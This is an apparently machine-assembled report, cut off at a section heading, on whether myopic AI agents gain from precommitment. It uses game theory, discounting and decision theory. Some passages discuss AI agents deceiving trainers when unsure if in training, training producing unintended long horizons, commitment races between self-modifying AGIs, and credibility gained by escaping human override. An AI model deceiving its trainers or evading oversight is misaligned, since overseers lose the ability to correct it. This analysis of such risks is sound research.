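# Whether Short-Sighted AI Agents Have Reason to Precommit

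## What precommitment is and what makes an agent short-sighted

Precommitment means removing or penalising one's own later options so that others, seeing the restriction, choose differently. Trade unions, governments and house buyers all do it. Researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal, will too. The answer depends largely on how far ahead the agent looks. Binding oneself usually brings an immediate loss, if only of flexibility, while the gain comes after others have reacted. An agent that considers only immediate effects may therefore find no benefit to outweigh the loss.

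### How fewer options can bring a better result

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to a buyer. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him, because he would still be better off buying at $18,000 than not buying. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He has given up every deal between $16,000 and $20,000, so a seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept that price.

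In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that the idea of binding oneself came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it used for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. Game theorists had mostly assumed away the question of whether a player can make a firm commitment. According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who rebuilt much of game theory in the 1960s and after, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much this question matters.

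People also use "precommitment" for a bond against one's own weakness. The 2026 essay *Precommitments* opens with Odysseus, whose crew ties him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The rope works whether or not the Sirens notice it, whereas the bet Schelling's buyer makes helps him only if it changes what the seller does. This report is about commitments like the buyer's.

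For such a bond to work, the other side must see it, believe it and still be able to respond.

Schelling shows what goes wrong when the parties can't see each other's commitments by imagining a society in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller know each other's limits, the first to attach the words to an offer wins. He then has them bargain by post, where each letter binds its writer when signed but the other party learns of it only on delivery. Both may sign letters that commit them to incompatible prices, and no sale takes place.

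Getting the other side to believe a commitment is harder. Even with the bet on the house, the seller can go to the third party, threaten to sell at $16,000 (in which case the third party collects nothing) and offer a small sum for releasing the buyer. Schelling's remedy is to bet with a third party who is expensive to reach, or with a great many third parties. Loopholes also make a commitment less believable, because an opponent who sees room for discretion expects the bound party to use it. For an AI agent, the obvious loophole is its owner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an agent's commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more control to the agent.

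Timing matters because the other party must still be able to respond. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who had the final opportunity to prevent an accident. A commitment leaves that opportunity with the other party. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop forces the other driver to yield, provided that she realises it and can still brake. If she has already lost control of her car, his speeding up only makes a crash certain.

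### The game of Chicken

In the standard model, the two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver listed on the left, and the second is the payoff to the driver listed on top.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both drivers would be content with 3 each, but that outcome is unstable because a driver who expects the other to swerve can get 4 by going straight. Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither driver gains by changing course alone (a Nash equilibrium). In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but the payoffs don't determine which driver goes straight.

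In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability *p*. Swerving then earns 1 with probability *p* and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*p*. Going straight earns 0 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 4*p*. A driver is willing to randomise only if the two averages are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/2. Each driver therefore goes straight half the time and earns 2 on average, and they crash in one encounter out of four.

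If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can swerve for 1 or crash for 0, and so swerves. The committed driver gets 4. This is the game's Stackelberg payoff, which a player earns by committing first to its best strategy when the other player best-responds, meaning it takes the action with the highest payoff for itself given the commitment. Committing to a random choice would not earn more. If the committed driver goes straight with probability *q*, the other swerves as long as *q* is at least 1/2, and the committed driver averages 3 + *q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. If *q* is below 1/2, the other driver goes straight and the committed driver gets at most 1.

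A driver who commits to going straight gets 4 instead of the 2 expected in the random equilibrium, while the other driver gets 1 instead of 2. Their combined payoff rises from 4 to 5 because nobody crashes. If both commit to going straight, both get 0. A driver who commits to swerving gets 1, a small example of how others can exploit an agent bound to inflexible cooperation, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns.

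A shared understanding can settle who yields without a bond. Myerson analyses a close relative of Chicken in which two people may each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. In the random equilibrium, each claims with probability 0.99, they fight about 98 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of zero. If both understand that one of them owns the asset, the owner claims it and the other defers, and neither has to precommit. Conventions like this can largely replace commitment among people who share them, but it is an open question whether AI agents from different makers would share any.

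### The commitment race

Where no convention settles the matter, each side wants to bind itself first. Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) raised this as a worry about advanced AI. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before the others do, but they may all end up with incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and added in 2020 that he thought the problem was among the most important to work on.

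*The Commitment Races problem* starts from an unusually narrow definition of a "consequentialist" as an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and gives no weight to history. If a rival maliciously removes its good options, the agent ignores the malice and takes the best option left.

Kokotajlo infers from this that such agents are both cowards and bullies. They are cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, and so give in to credible threats. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. When two of them meet, the one that has already committed to a course of action can largely dictate what the other does. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the world or its rival. Commitments that agents make without knowing about one another can conflict.

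His illustration involves two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across most intellectual work. Each rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both rules are meant to be fair, but when the systems meet years later, each judges the other's demand to be bullying and neither can back down.

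Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn about each other, each on its own timeline, which need not match the order of events in time. A consequentialist yields to the commitments it already knows about when it chooses. An agent that can read a rival's code might foresee on Monday a commitment that the rival will make only on Tuesday, and yield in advance. Schelling had noticed something similar about messages. A negotiator whom nobody can reach has an advantage, provided that the other side knows he is unreachable, because no news of a rival's commitment can deter him from making his own.

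One objection is that clever systems would foresee the collision and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they would all gain from thinking longer, but each gains individually from committing sooner, so they may commit before they are as wise as they could have been. Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, that others would find this commitment easier to believe, and that some AGIs may be hard to punish for making threats. He grants that reputation restrains bullying in ordinary life, where nobody hands over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying. His reply about code is a conjecture about future systems, and the human override counts against it because a rule in an agent's code binds the agent only while the operator leaves the code alone.

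All of this assumes agents that value the later effects of binding themselves. Kokotajlo's definition does not specify how far ahead an agent looks, and shortening that distance affects his two habits differently. Giving in takes no foresight, since a driver who sees that the other has no steering wheel does better by swerving immediately. Throwing out one's own wheel benefits a driver only once the other has reacted. The kind of bond also matters. Schelling observes that a threat made to a continuing partner gets its credibility from the long-run value of being known to carry out threats. An agent indifferent to the long run cannot pledge its reputation in this way, though a bet or contract that penalises a breach immediately could still hold it. So a short-sighted agent seems to be a coward in Kokotajlo's sense but may lack the motive to bully. How much foresight that motive requires depends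 on what the agent gives up to bind itself and how long it must wait for the benefit.

### Horizon, episode and discount factor

An agent's horizon is how far into the future it counts consequences when it chooses. The precise vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training sums the reward that it credits to an agent's actions. A game of chess is a natural one, because it ends and the next game starts afresh. Some tasks have no natural end, and for these designers use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is the weight from 0 to 1 put on reward one step later. If R₁ is the reward that follows immediately on an action, R₂ the next and so on, the agent learns to maximise

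R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

A reward *k* steps ahead counts for γ^(*k*−1) of what it would be worth immediately, according to lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2020). At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead keeps about 39 percent of its value, and at γ = 0.5 about 0.2 percent. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward, R₁, counts, and the agent is described in the slides as "myopic".

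Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards, whereas the end of an episode excludes all later rewards. If a driver throws out the wheel and the other driver swerves, the payoff of 4 counts only if both events happen in the same episode. For this reason, the usual sense of "myopic" in AI safety is a little wider than γ = 0. LessWrong's *Myopia*, an entry on a web forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a perfectly myopic AI agent as one that works only on the current query or task and makes no attempt to influence what comes after. A task can contain many steps, so a precommitment may pay off within it.

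### What training optimises and what the agent learns

Designers choose what to call an episode, and the label can be wrong. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two meanings of the word. The "intuitive" episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a chess game or a conversation with a user, at the end of which designers give the model a reward. The "incentivized" episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively penalises the model for not optimising. If training runs from January to July 2023, no later event can have affected the model, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be far shorter.

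The period that designers call an episode can be shorter than the period over which training optimises. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that each day can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If the designers call each day an episode but training pushes the agent to give, training is optimising over more than one episode. Some learning algorithms do push this way even though their designers set them to ignore future episodes. The same can happen with language models if each prediction of a word fragment is called an episode. The standard architecture lets computation done at one fragment help with later ones, and training rewards this.

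Adding selection to ordinary training can also lengthen an agent's time horizon. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the designers keep the one that does best in the last game. Any agent able to sacrifice early games for a better final one would have an advantage. He says his understanding of the algorithms is hazy, and he advises examining each training process closely and running experiments before trusting that it produces short-sighted agents.

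Even when designers get the episode right, that doesn't settle whether the trained agent is short-sighted. Myopic training credits an action only with reward from the same step or a short episode. A myopic agent chooses only by near consequences, however it was trained. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger stress in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) that myopic training might produce a myopic agent but doesn't guarantee one. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want coins for all time. Both goals might earn the same reward, in which case reward alone would not favor the shorter-term goal during training. He adds that evolution never selected for caring about the next trillion years, yet some people do. Experiments are needed to find out how often myopic training fails to produce a myopic agent in practice.

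A short-sighted agent can also seem far-sighted. Xu and Hubinger describe a button that gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that maximises only the current episode's reward presses it, so refraining looks like foresight. But an agent whose only goal is "do not press the button" also refrains, without considering the next episode. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. The fact that an AI agent binds itself is therefore not enough to show that it was seeking the later gain.

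Xu and Hubinger care about this because deceiving one's trainers means giving up reward now for reward later, and an agent that never makes that trade would seem safer. Refusing that trade also matters for commitment, and it raises the questions of whether short-sighted agents would ever bind themselves, whether any that training produces would stay short-sighted once people use them for long tasks, and whether a rival that has already committed itself could exploit them.

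## Calculations: when binding oneself pays within a limited horizon

Simple arithmetic shows when an agent gains by binding itself. Suppose that binding costs *c* now. In each of *n* later encounters, one per step, the agent then does better by *g* because its rivals see the bond and respond to it. When the agent decides, the gain from the next encounter counts for γ*g*, the one after that for γ²*g*, and so on. Binding therefore pays when

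*g*(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) > *c*

In Chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 4 instead of the 2 expected in the random equilibrium, so *g* = 2. If binding costs 1 and there is one encounter, binding is worthwhile only if 2γ > 1, so γ must exceed 0.5. If binding costs 3, one encounter is not enough at any discount factor. Two encounters are enough if 2γ + 2γ² > 3, which requires γ above about 0.82. At γ = 0, the discounted gain is zero, so binding is not worthwhile at any positive cost, however many encounters lie ahead.

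The table shows the value that γ must exceed for other combinations, with *g* = 2 throughout.

| Encounters | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | never pays | never pays |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Each extra encounter adds less to a bond's value than the one before. With no limit on the number of encounters, their discount weights add up to γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 that sum is 1, so the agent would give up at most 2 for a permanent bond. At γ = 0.9 it would give up at most 18, and at γ = 0.99 at most 198. Even a bond that lasts for years is therefore worth little to an agent with a low discount factor.

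The gain of 2 assumes that the rival would otherwise have chosen at random. If she would have swerved anyway, the agent can go straight and collect 4 without a bond, so the bond adds nothing. If she would have gone straight, the unbound agent's best choice is to swerve and collect 1, so a bond that makes her swerve adds 3. Let *p* be the probability that she goes straight when she faces no bond. The unbound agent earns the larger of 3 − 2*p* and 4 − 4*p*, so the bond is worth 4*p* if *p* is at most 1/2 and 1 + 2*p* if *p* is higher. An agent that puts *p* at 1/4 expects a gain of only 1, and would never pay 1 for a bond that works only once. An agent that puts *p* at 1 would pay that price at any γ above 1/3.

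These gains require a rival who sees the bond and can still swerve. If she doesn't see it, she keeps choosing at random, and the committed driver averages 2, the same as without the bond. If she sees it with probability *s*, the expected gain is 2*s*. A bond that lowers his payoff by 1 and works for only one game is therefore worthwhile only if she is more likely than not to see it.

### Where the rival's response falls

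So far we have assumed that the agent gives every encounter some weight, however small. Many agents in training give no weight to anything after the episode ends, and for them the timing of the rival's response matters a great deal.

Suppose an agent gives full weight to every reward in its ten-step episode and none to anything later. If it can bind itself only at the last step, and it meets its rival in the next episode, all the gains from binding itself come too late to affect its choice. It will refuse to bind itself even if doing so would reduce its current reward only trivially and a thousand profitable encounters may follow.

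The rival's response and the payoff can also fall inside the episode, even a very short one. Suppose the agent binds itself at step 1, the rival sees the bond at step 2, and they meet at step 3. An agent that doesn't discount within the episode will accept any loss below 2 to bind itself. With γ = 0.9, that limit falls to 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, because the gain arrives two steps after the loss. This agent is myopic in the usual AI safety sense but still has an ordinary reason to precommit. The reason weakens as the episode runs out. An agent that doesn't discount and has an encounter at every remaining step would accept a loss of 3 for a bond while at least two encounters remain, but not when only one is left.

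Even an agent with γ = 0 will bind itself if one reward covers the bond, the response and the payoff. For example, a purchasing agent's only action might be to send one message containing an offer and an enforceable penalty for paying more. The environment computes the reward for that message only after the seller's software replies and the sale goes through or fails. With the payoffs from Chicken, the agent compares 4 − *c* with 2, and binds itself whenever *c* is below 2. The discount factor doesn't affect this choice because there is no later reward to discount. It sets the weight of the next reward, but the environment's designer decides how much happens before that reward arrives.

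Whether the rival responds within the agent's horizon therefore matters more than the horizon's length. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps gains nothing from a bond if its rival responds at step 1,001, while an agent with γ = 0 gains if its immediate reward is given only after the rival responds. Discounting without a cut-off has a similar but more gradual effect. If a bond reduces reward by 1 now and adds 2 when the rival responds *k* steps later, it is worthwhile only when 2γᵏ exceeds 1. This requires γ above 0.5 for a response after one step, about 0.93 after ten steps, and about 0.993 after a hundred.

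The calculations so far assume that the loss from binding comes before the gain. When the order is reversed, short-sightedness makes an agent too willing to bind itself. Suppose somebody offers a payment now for a legally enforceable promise that will lose the agent 6 at the next step. The agent accepts any payment above 6γ, which is just over 3 at γ = 0.5 and any positive amount at γ = 0. A rival could therefore bind a short-sighted agent by paying it early. The economist Robert Strotz described similar behavior in people in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He observed that the United States Army customarily gave volunteers a furlough from the day they enlisted, which attracted men who wanted the army's security but not immediately. He also remarked that every purchase on credit is a precommitment, and that many such purchases exchange future costs for a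 present pleasure.

### The cost of lost flexibility

A bond also rules out options that might later turn out to be better. In Chicken, suppose there is a probability *q* that the oncoming driver's steering has locked, so that she can't swerve. An unbound driver notices this in time, swerves and gets 1, while a driver who has thrown out his own steering wheel crashes and gets 0. If her steering works, he gets 4 with the bond and 2 without it. Binding therefore gains 2 with probability 1 − *q* and loses 1 with probability *q*, an average gain of 2 − 3*q*, which is negative once *q* passes 2/3. If making the bond also takes 1 from his payoff up front and γ is 0.9, binding leaves him worse off on average once *q* passes about 0.30.

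The driver might prefer to wait and see whether her steering works. If *q* is 0.1, the cost of binding is 1 and there is no discounting, binding immediately yields 4 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, less the cost, or 2.6 on average. Waiting, and then binding only if her steering works, yields 3 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, or 2.8 on average. But while he waits she may bind herself first, leaving him to swerve for 1. If the chance of that is *r*, the value of waiting falls to 2.8 − 1.8*r*, and binding immediately is better once *r* exceeds 1/9. A modest chance of being second is therefore enough to make a driver commit before he knows whether committing is safe, and this incentive is behind Kokotajlo's commitment races. An agent that gives no weight to the encounter doesn't have this incentive.

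Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because doing so reduces their flexibility. They are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and they will give something up to keep their choices open, just as they sometimes do to close one off. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, make a similar point about learning agents. A plan fixed at the start can go badly wrong in an environment with chance events, and the risk grows with the plan's length. For an agent that learns while acting on a person's behalf, they prefer a plan that can be re-evaluated along the way.

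A partial bond can reduce the loss. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied people who expect both to be tempted to overspend and to learn something about their needs that they can't know yet. They found that the best set of choices to leave such a person always has a minimum level of savings, which rules out the worst temptations and leaves other choices open. The driver's equivalent would be to commit to going straight unless the other car's steering has locked. But the other driver may pretend that her steering has locked, a problem that a savings floor doesn't have.

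### Binding one's own later self

An agent may want to rule out an option because it expects to choose badly later, even when no rival is watching. An AI agent could bind itself for this reason alone, and an observer could mistake that for strategy. Whether an agent has this motive depends on the shape of its discounting, which "short-sighted" doesn't specify.

Strotz asked when a person who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it tomorrow, if nothing unexpected happens. He assumed that the weight a person puts on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. He then proved that the person will still want to follow the plan only if this weight falls by the same proportion with each unit of delay, as the powers of γ do. He illustrates this with someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. If the relative importance he gives the two years has changed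 when 1957 arrives, he will want to revise the division.

An agent whose discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens can reverse its plans as a reward gets closer. Suppose that a reward *d* days away has weight 1/(1 + *d*). Then $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and worth 100, while the $110 is a day away and worth 110/2, or 55, so the agent takes the $100. An agent with a constant daily γ never reverses its choice. Valued on the day the $100 is due, the $110 is worth 104.5 at γ = 0.95, so the agent prefers to wait on both occasions, and 99 at γ = 0.9, so it prefers the $100 on both.

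According to Strotz, people who foresee such reversals can either precommit or plan consistently. They can precommit irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for a future self who misbehaves. Planning consistently means choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, giving up the interest. He wrote that precommitment is "never attractive" for someone who discounts at a constant rate. That result applies only to commitments against oneself, and a constant discounter with a high γ still gains by visibly binding itself when a rival will respond.

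Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, later extended the theorem to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent can use a new list of weights at every step. They proved that its plans stay consistent if and only if each new list is a scaled copy of what remains of the original, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of plans. They also showed that small departures from this condition, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

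Designers can limit an agent's horizon in different ways, and the choice affects whether the agent has a use for binding itself. An agent that counts every reward up to a fixed date and none afterwards is consistent until that date, but an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 one step later, then 3/4, and so on. An agent that looks only at the present step and the next waits at the start because 2/3 is more than 1/2. It waits again at the next step because 3/4 is more than 2/3, and it continues this way without ever collecting anything. A constant discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4. The agent with the moving window would do better if it could bind itself to stop at the second step, and at the first step it would willingly accept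 such a simple bond. An agent trained on a fixed episode has no such use for a bond within the episode.

Strictly speaking, an agent with γ = 0 fails Lattimore and Hutter's condition, since it gives tomorrow's reward a weight of 0 today and 1 tomorrow. This doesn't matter to the agent, because today's self doesn't care what tomorrow's self does and would give up no reward to control it. The same is true between episodes for an agent that counts only reward from the current episode. The interesting cases lie between that extreme and constant discounting. Lattimore and Hutter mention an agent that knows it will become myopic for a while and might give up some reward beforehand to fix what it will do.

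### Present bias and the price of a bond

Economists often model the human tendency with an extra weight β, between 0 and 1, that an agent with present bias applies to everything later than the present moment. The version in *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) also includes ordinary discounting at a constant rate, which the following example omits.

Suppose that working takes 6 units of utility tomorrow and returns 8 the day after, and that the agent weights all future utility by β. Today, the plan is worth β(8 − 6) = 2β, so the agent intends to work. Tomorrow, the effort is immediate and only the return is weighted by β, so working is worth 8β − 6. This is negative when β is below 0.75, and the agent will shirk. If it knows that, it would give up as much as 2β today for a bond that forces it to work. The bond is worth 1.4 at β = 0.7 and 0.6 at β = 0.3, and its value approaches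 0 as β does. At β = 0.75 or above, the agent doesn't need a bond. An agent with a constant discount factor γ never needs one, because working is worth γ(8γ − 6) today and 8γ − 6 tomorrow. These values always have the same sign, so the agent either works as planned or never planned to work.

Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, uses a version with adjustable effort, in which an agent chooses effort *e* at an immediate cost of ½*e*² for a later benefit of *e*. A period ahead, the agent plans *e* = 1, but when the time comes, it multiplies the benefit by β and supplies only *e* = β. A bond that holds it to the plan is worth ½β(1 − β)². This value is zero at β = 1, where the agent keeps its plans unaided, and at β = 0, where it places no value on the future. It peaks at β = 1/3. Self-binding is therefore most valuable to a moderately short-sighted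 agent that cares about the future and knows it won't keep to its plan.

The formula also helps to explain why people so rarely pay for such bonds. The bond is worth (1 − β)² of the plan's value to the agent. Laibson reports a work experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which the average β was 0.927. At that value, a bond in his example adds about half of one percent. In the experiment, 48 of 80 people accepted a free commitment, but they were generally unwilling to pay for one. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), Laibson adds uncertainty about how valuable one's time will be and a direct price for the bond. With realistic numbers, these often outweigh the benefit that people perceive.

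Present bias also changes the calculation against rivals. In the Chicken example, with a gain of 2 in each of ten later encounters, an agent with γ = 0.3 values the ten together at about 0.86, because each counts for 0.3 times as much as the one before. An agent with β = 0.3 and no other discounting values them at 0.3 × 20, or 6, because β reduces every later encounter equally. Both would turn down a bond that costs 1 if it helped in only one encounter. For ten encounters, the present-biased agent would pay several times that price, while the agent with γ = 0.3 would still refuse.

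### Knowing one's own bias

The 2β price assumes that the agent foresees its shirking. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish "sophisticated" people, who know what their later selves will prefer, from "naive" people, who expect their later selves to share today's preferences. Only sophisticated people would want to limit their later choices. In the effort example, a naive agent with β = 0.5 expects to work tomorrow, so it sees no reason to pay to bind itself today, and then it shirks.

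*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulates agents that walk through a small grid looking for somewhere to eat, with the same curve of weights as in the $100 example. In such a model, the naive and sophisticated types can differ by little more than how they predict their own later choices. The naive agent predicts them as though it will still be viewing the options from a distance, and the sophisticated agent predicts them as the options will look on arrival. The naive agent takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. The sophisticated agent avoids the shop by a longer route, taking extra steps to restrict its later choices.

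An agent that does not bind its later self can still plan around it, which limits what a bond is worth. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the first self can take a sure outcome that it values at 8, or go on towards one that it values at 9. If it goes on, the second self will divert to an outcome that the first self values at only 5, so without a bond the first self takes the 8. A bond on the second self is therefore worth 1, the difference between 9 and 8, and not 4, the difference between 9 and 5.

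Naivety can do more harm than a missed opportunity to commit, since a better-informed party can write a contract that exploits it. Laibson sets out the problem for a firm that hires naive workers. A worker with β = 0.5, for example, could get 0.5 elsewhere. The firm offers a wage of 1 for effort 1, which costs the worker 0.5, and a wage of 0.25 for effort 0.5, which costs 0.125. When signing, the worker expects to choose the high effort and net 0.5, the same as elsewhere. At work, the effort is immediate but the wage comes later and counts for half, so both options are worth exactly zero, and a tiny addition to the lower wage makes the worker choose the low effort. The worker ends up with 0.125, and the firm keeps 0.25 of the 0.5 that the effort produces. A sophisticated worker would have foreseen this and turned the contract down. The exploitation depends on both the worker's bias and the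 wrong forecast, and the firm needs to know about both.

An agent may not stay naive, however, if it can compare its plans with what it did. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, model a person who repeatedly faces the same decision about when to quit, such as a gambler in a casino. After each round, she assumes her later selves will do what they did last time, and chooses again on that basis. She needs no forecast at the last step, and each round corrects her forecast for at least one more step back from the end. In a problem with *T* periods, her behaviour matches a sophisticated agent's after at most *T* − 1 rounds. An AI agent with a reliable record of its own past choices could in principle learn about itself this way. It might then start to value bonds it had ignored, unless its present bias were extreme. At β = 0.05, an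 agent that predicted its shirking perfectly in the effort example would still give up no more than 0.1 to prevent it.

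## Arguments from decision theory about agents that ignore the future

The calculations so far include only what happens after the agent chooses, so an agent that gives later reward no weight never gives up reward now for a commitment whose benefit comes later. Some decision theorists take more into account when they evaluate choices, and on their views such an agent can have a reason to act as if it had bound itself.

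Under causal decision theory, an agent rates each action by what the action would bring about. Under evidential decision theory, it rates each action by how well it would expect to do if it learned that it had taken that action, so anything correlated with the choice counts, even if the choice does not cause it. Under functional decision theory and its relatives, the agent asks which policy, or general rule, it would do best to follow, given that others may have predicted that policy.

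### Agents that reason alike

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent +1 now and takes 10 from whichever agent acts in the next episode. An agent that cares only about its own episode has reason to press it. But if it believes that the agent in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does, it expects that agent to have made the same choice. If both press, it gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a net of −9. If both refrain, it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks better, even though the agent still cares only about its own episode. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

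Evidential reasoning can favor refraining even if the two agents don't match perfectly. Let *a* be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and *b* the probability that it pressed if this agent refrains. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10*a* and refraining −10*b*, so an evidential reasoner refrains whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.1. A causal reasoner points out that the predecessor has already acted. If *p* is the probability that it pressed, pressing is worth 1 − 10*p* and refraining −10*p*, so pressing is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

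The first agent in the chain has no predecessor, so it loses 1 by refraining. An evidential reasoner that knows it is first will press. One that is unsure whether it is first, and expects any predecessor to make the same choice it does, will refrain if it thinks the chance that it is first is below 90 percent.

The same dispute arises in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy of itself, and many decision theorists accept that this is rational. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and think it is prudent to cooperate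 even with an opponent who takes the same action only 90 percent of the time. Cooperating with such an opponent yields an average of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for defecting.

In Chicken, two drivers who know that they will choose alike each get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they go straight, so both swerve without needing to precommit. This reasoning therefore makes a short-sighted agent act as if it had precommitted to cooperating, but it gives the agent no reason to bully.

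Some language models already reason this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated once similarity reached a threshold between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker over whom it had no control. The game had only one round, so there was no later reward to consider, and the models that cooperated mostly explained their choice as the one with the best payoff for themselves.

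It is less clear how far the models were calculating. Three of the nine cooperated even when they were told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were pure noise. The experimenters also sampled each decision only ten times.

Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for players who reason like this. Each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability *b*. At *b* = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 the players settle on the strategy that is best for both when both use it. In Chicken, suppose both drivers plan to swerve and one considers going straight with a small probability *q*. He gains about *q*, because he gets 4 instead of 3 when the other swerves, and loses about 2*bq*, because the other may also go straight, leaving him with 1 instead of 3. So both swerving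 is stable once *b* is at least 1/2.

Evidential reasoning can also be exploited. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that trades stocks faces a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He writes to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays, although the payment does nothing to prevent one. Its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that always refuses.

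### Not knowing which step one is in

A causal reasoner may also refrain from pressing the button if it doesn't know where it is in the sequence. In another version of the example, each press takes 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000. If the agent gives probability *p* to being one of those agents, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10*p*, so it refrains if *p* exceeds 10 percent. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be at any step of a run would refrain if the run had at least 1,112 steps.

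This argument works because the agent's press might harm the agent itself within its horizon. Without that possibility, uncertainty about which episode it is in gives a causal reasoner no reason to refrain. With the original button, the harm always falls on the next agent, so a causal reasoner presses however unsure it is.

Xu and Hubinger give a second example, in which Alice and Bob play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with an even chance that their actions will be swapped. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If Bob cooperates, defecting gives Alice an even chance of 2 or −1, an average of 0.5, which is less than the 1 she would get by cooperating. If Bob defects, cooperating gives her 0.5 on average and defecting gives her −1. She therefore cooperates in both cases, without any concern for Bob or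 the future. Cooperating is the better choice whatever Bob does as long as the chance of a swap exceeds one in three.

An AI agent might be similarly unsure whether it is in training or in use. Xu and Hubinger suggest that it might then deceive its trainers, because what it would gain if it is in use could outweigh what it would lose if it is in training.

### Deferring to a past self

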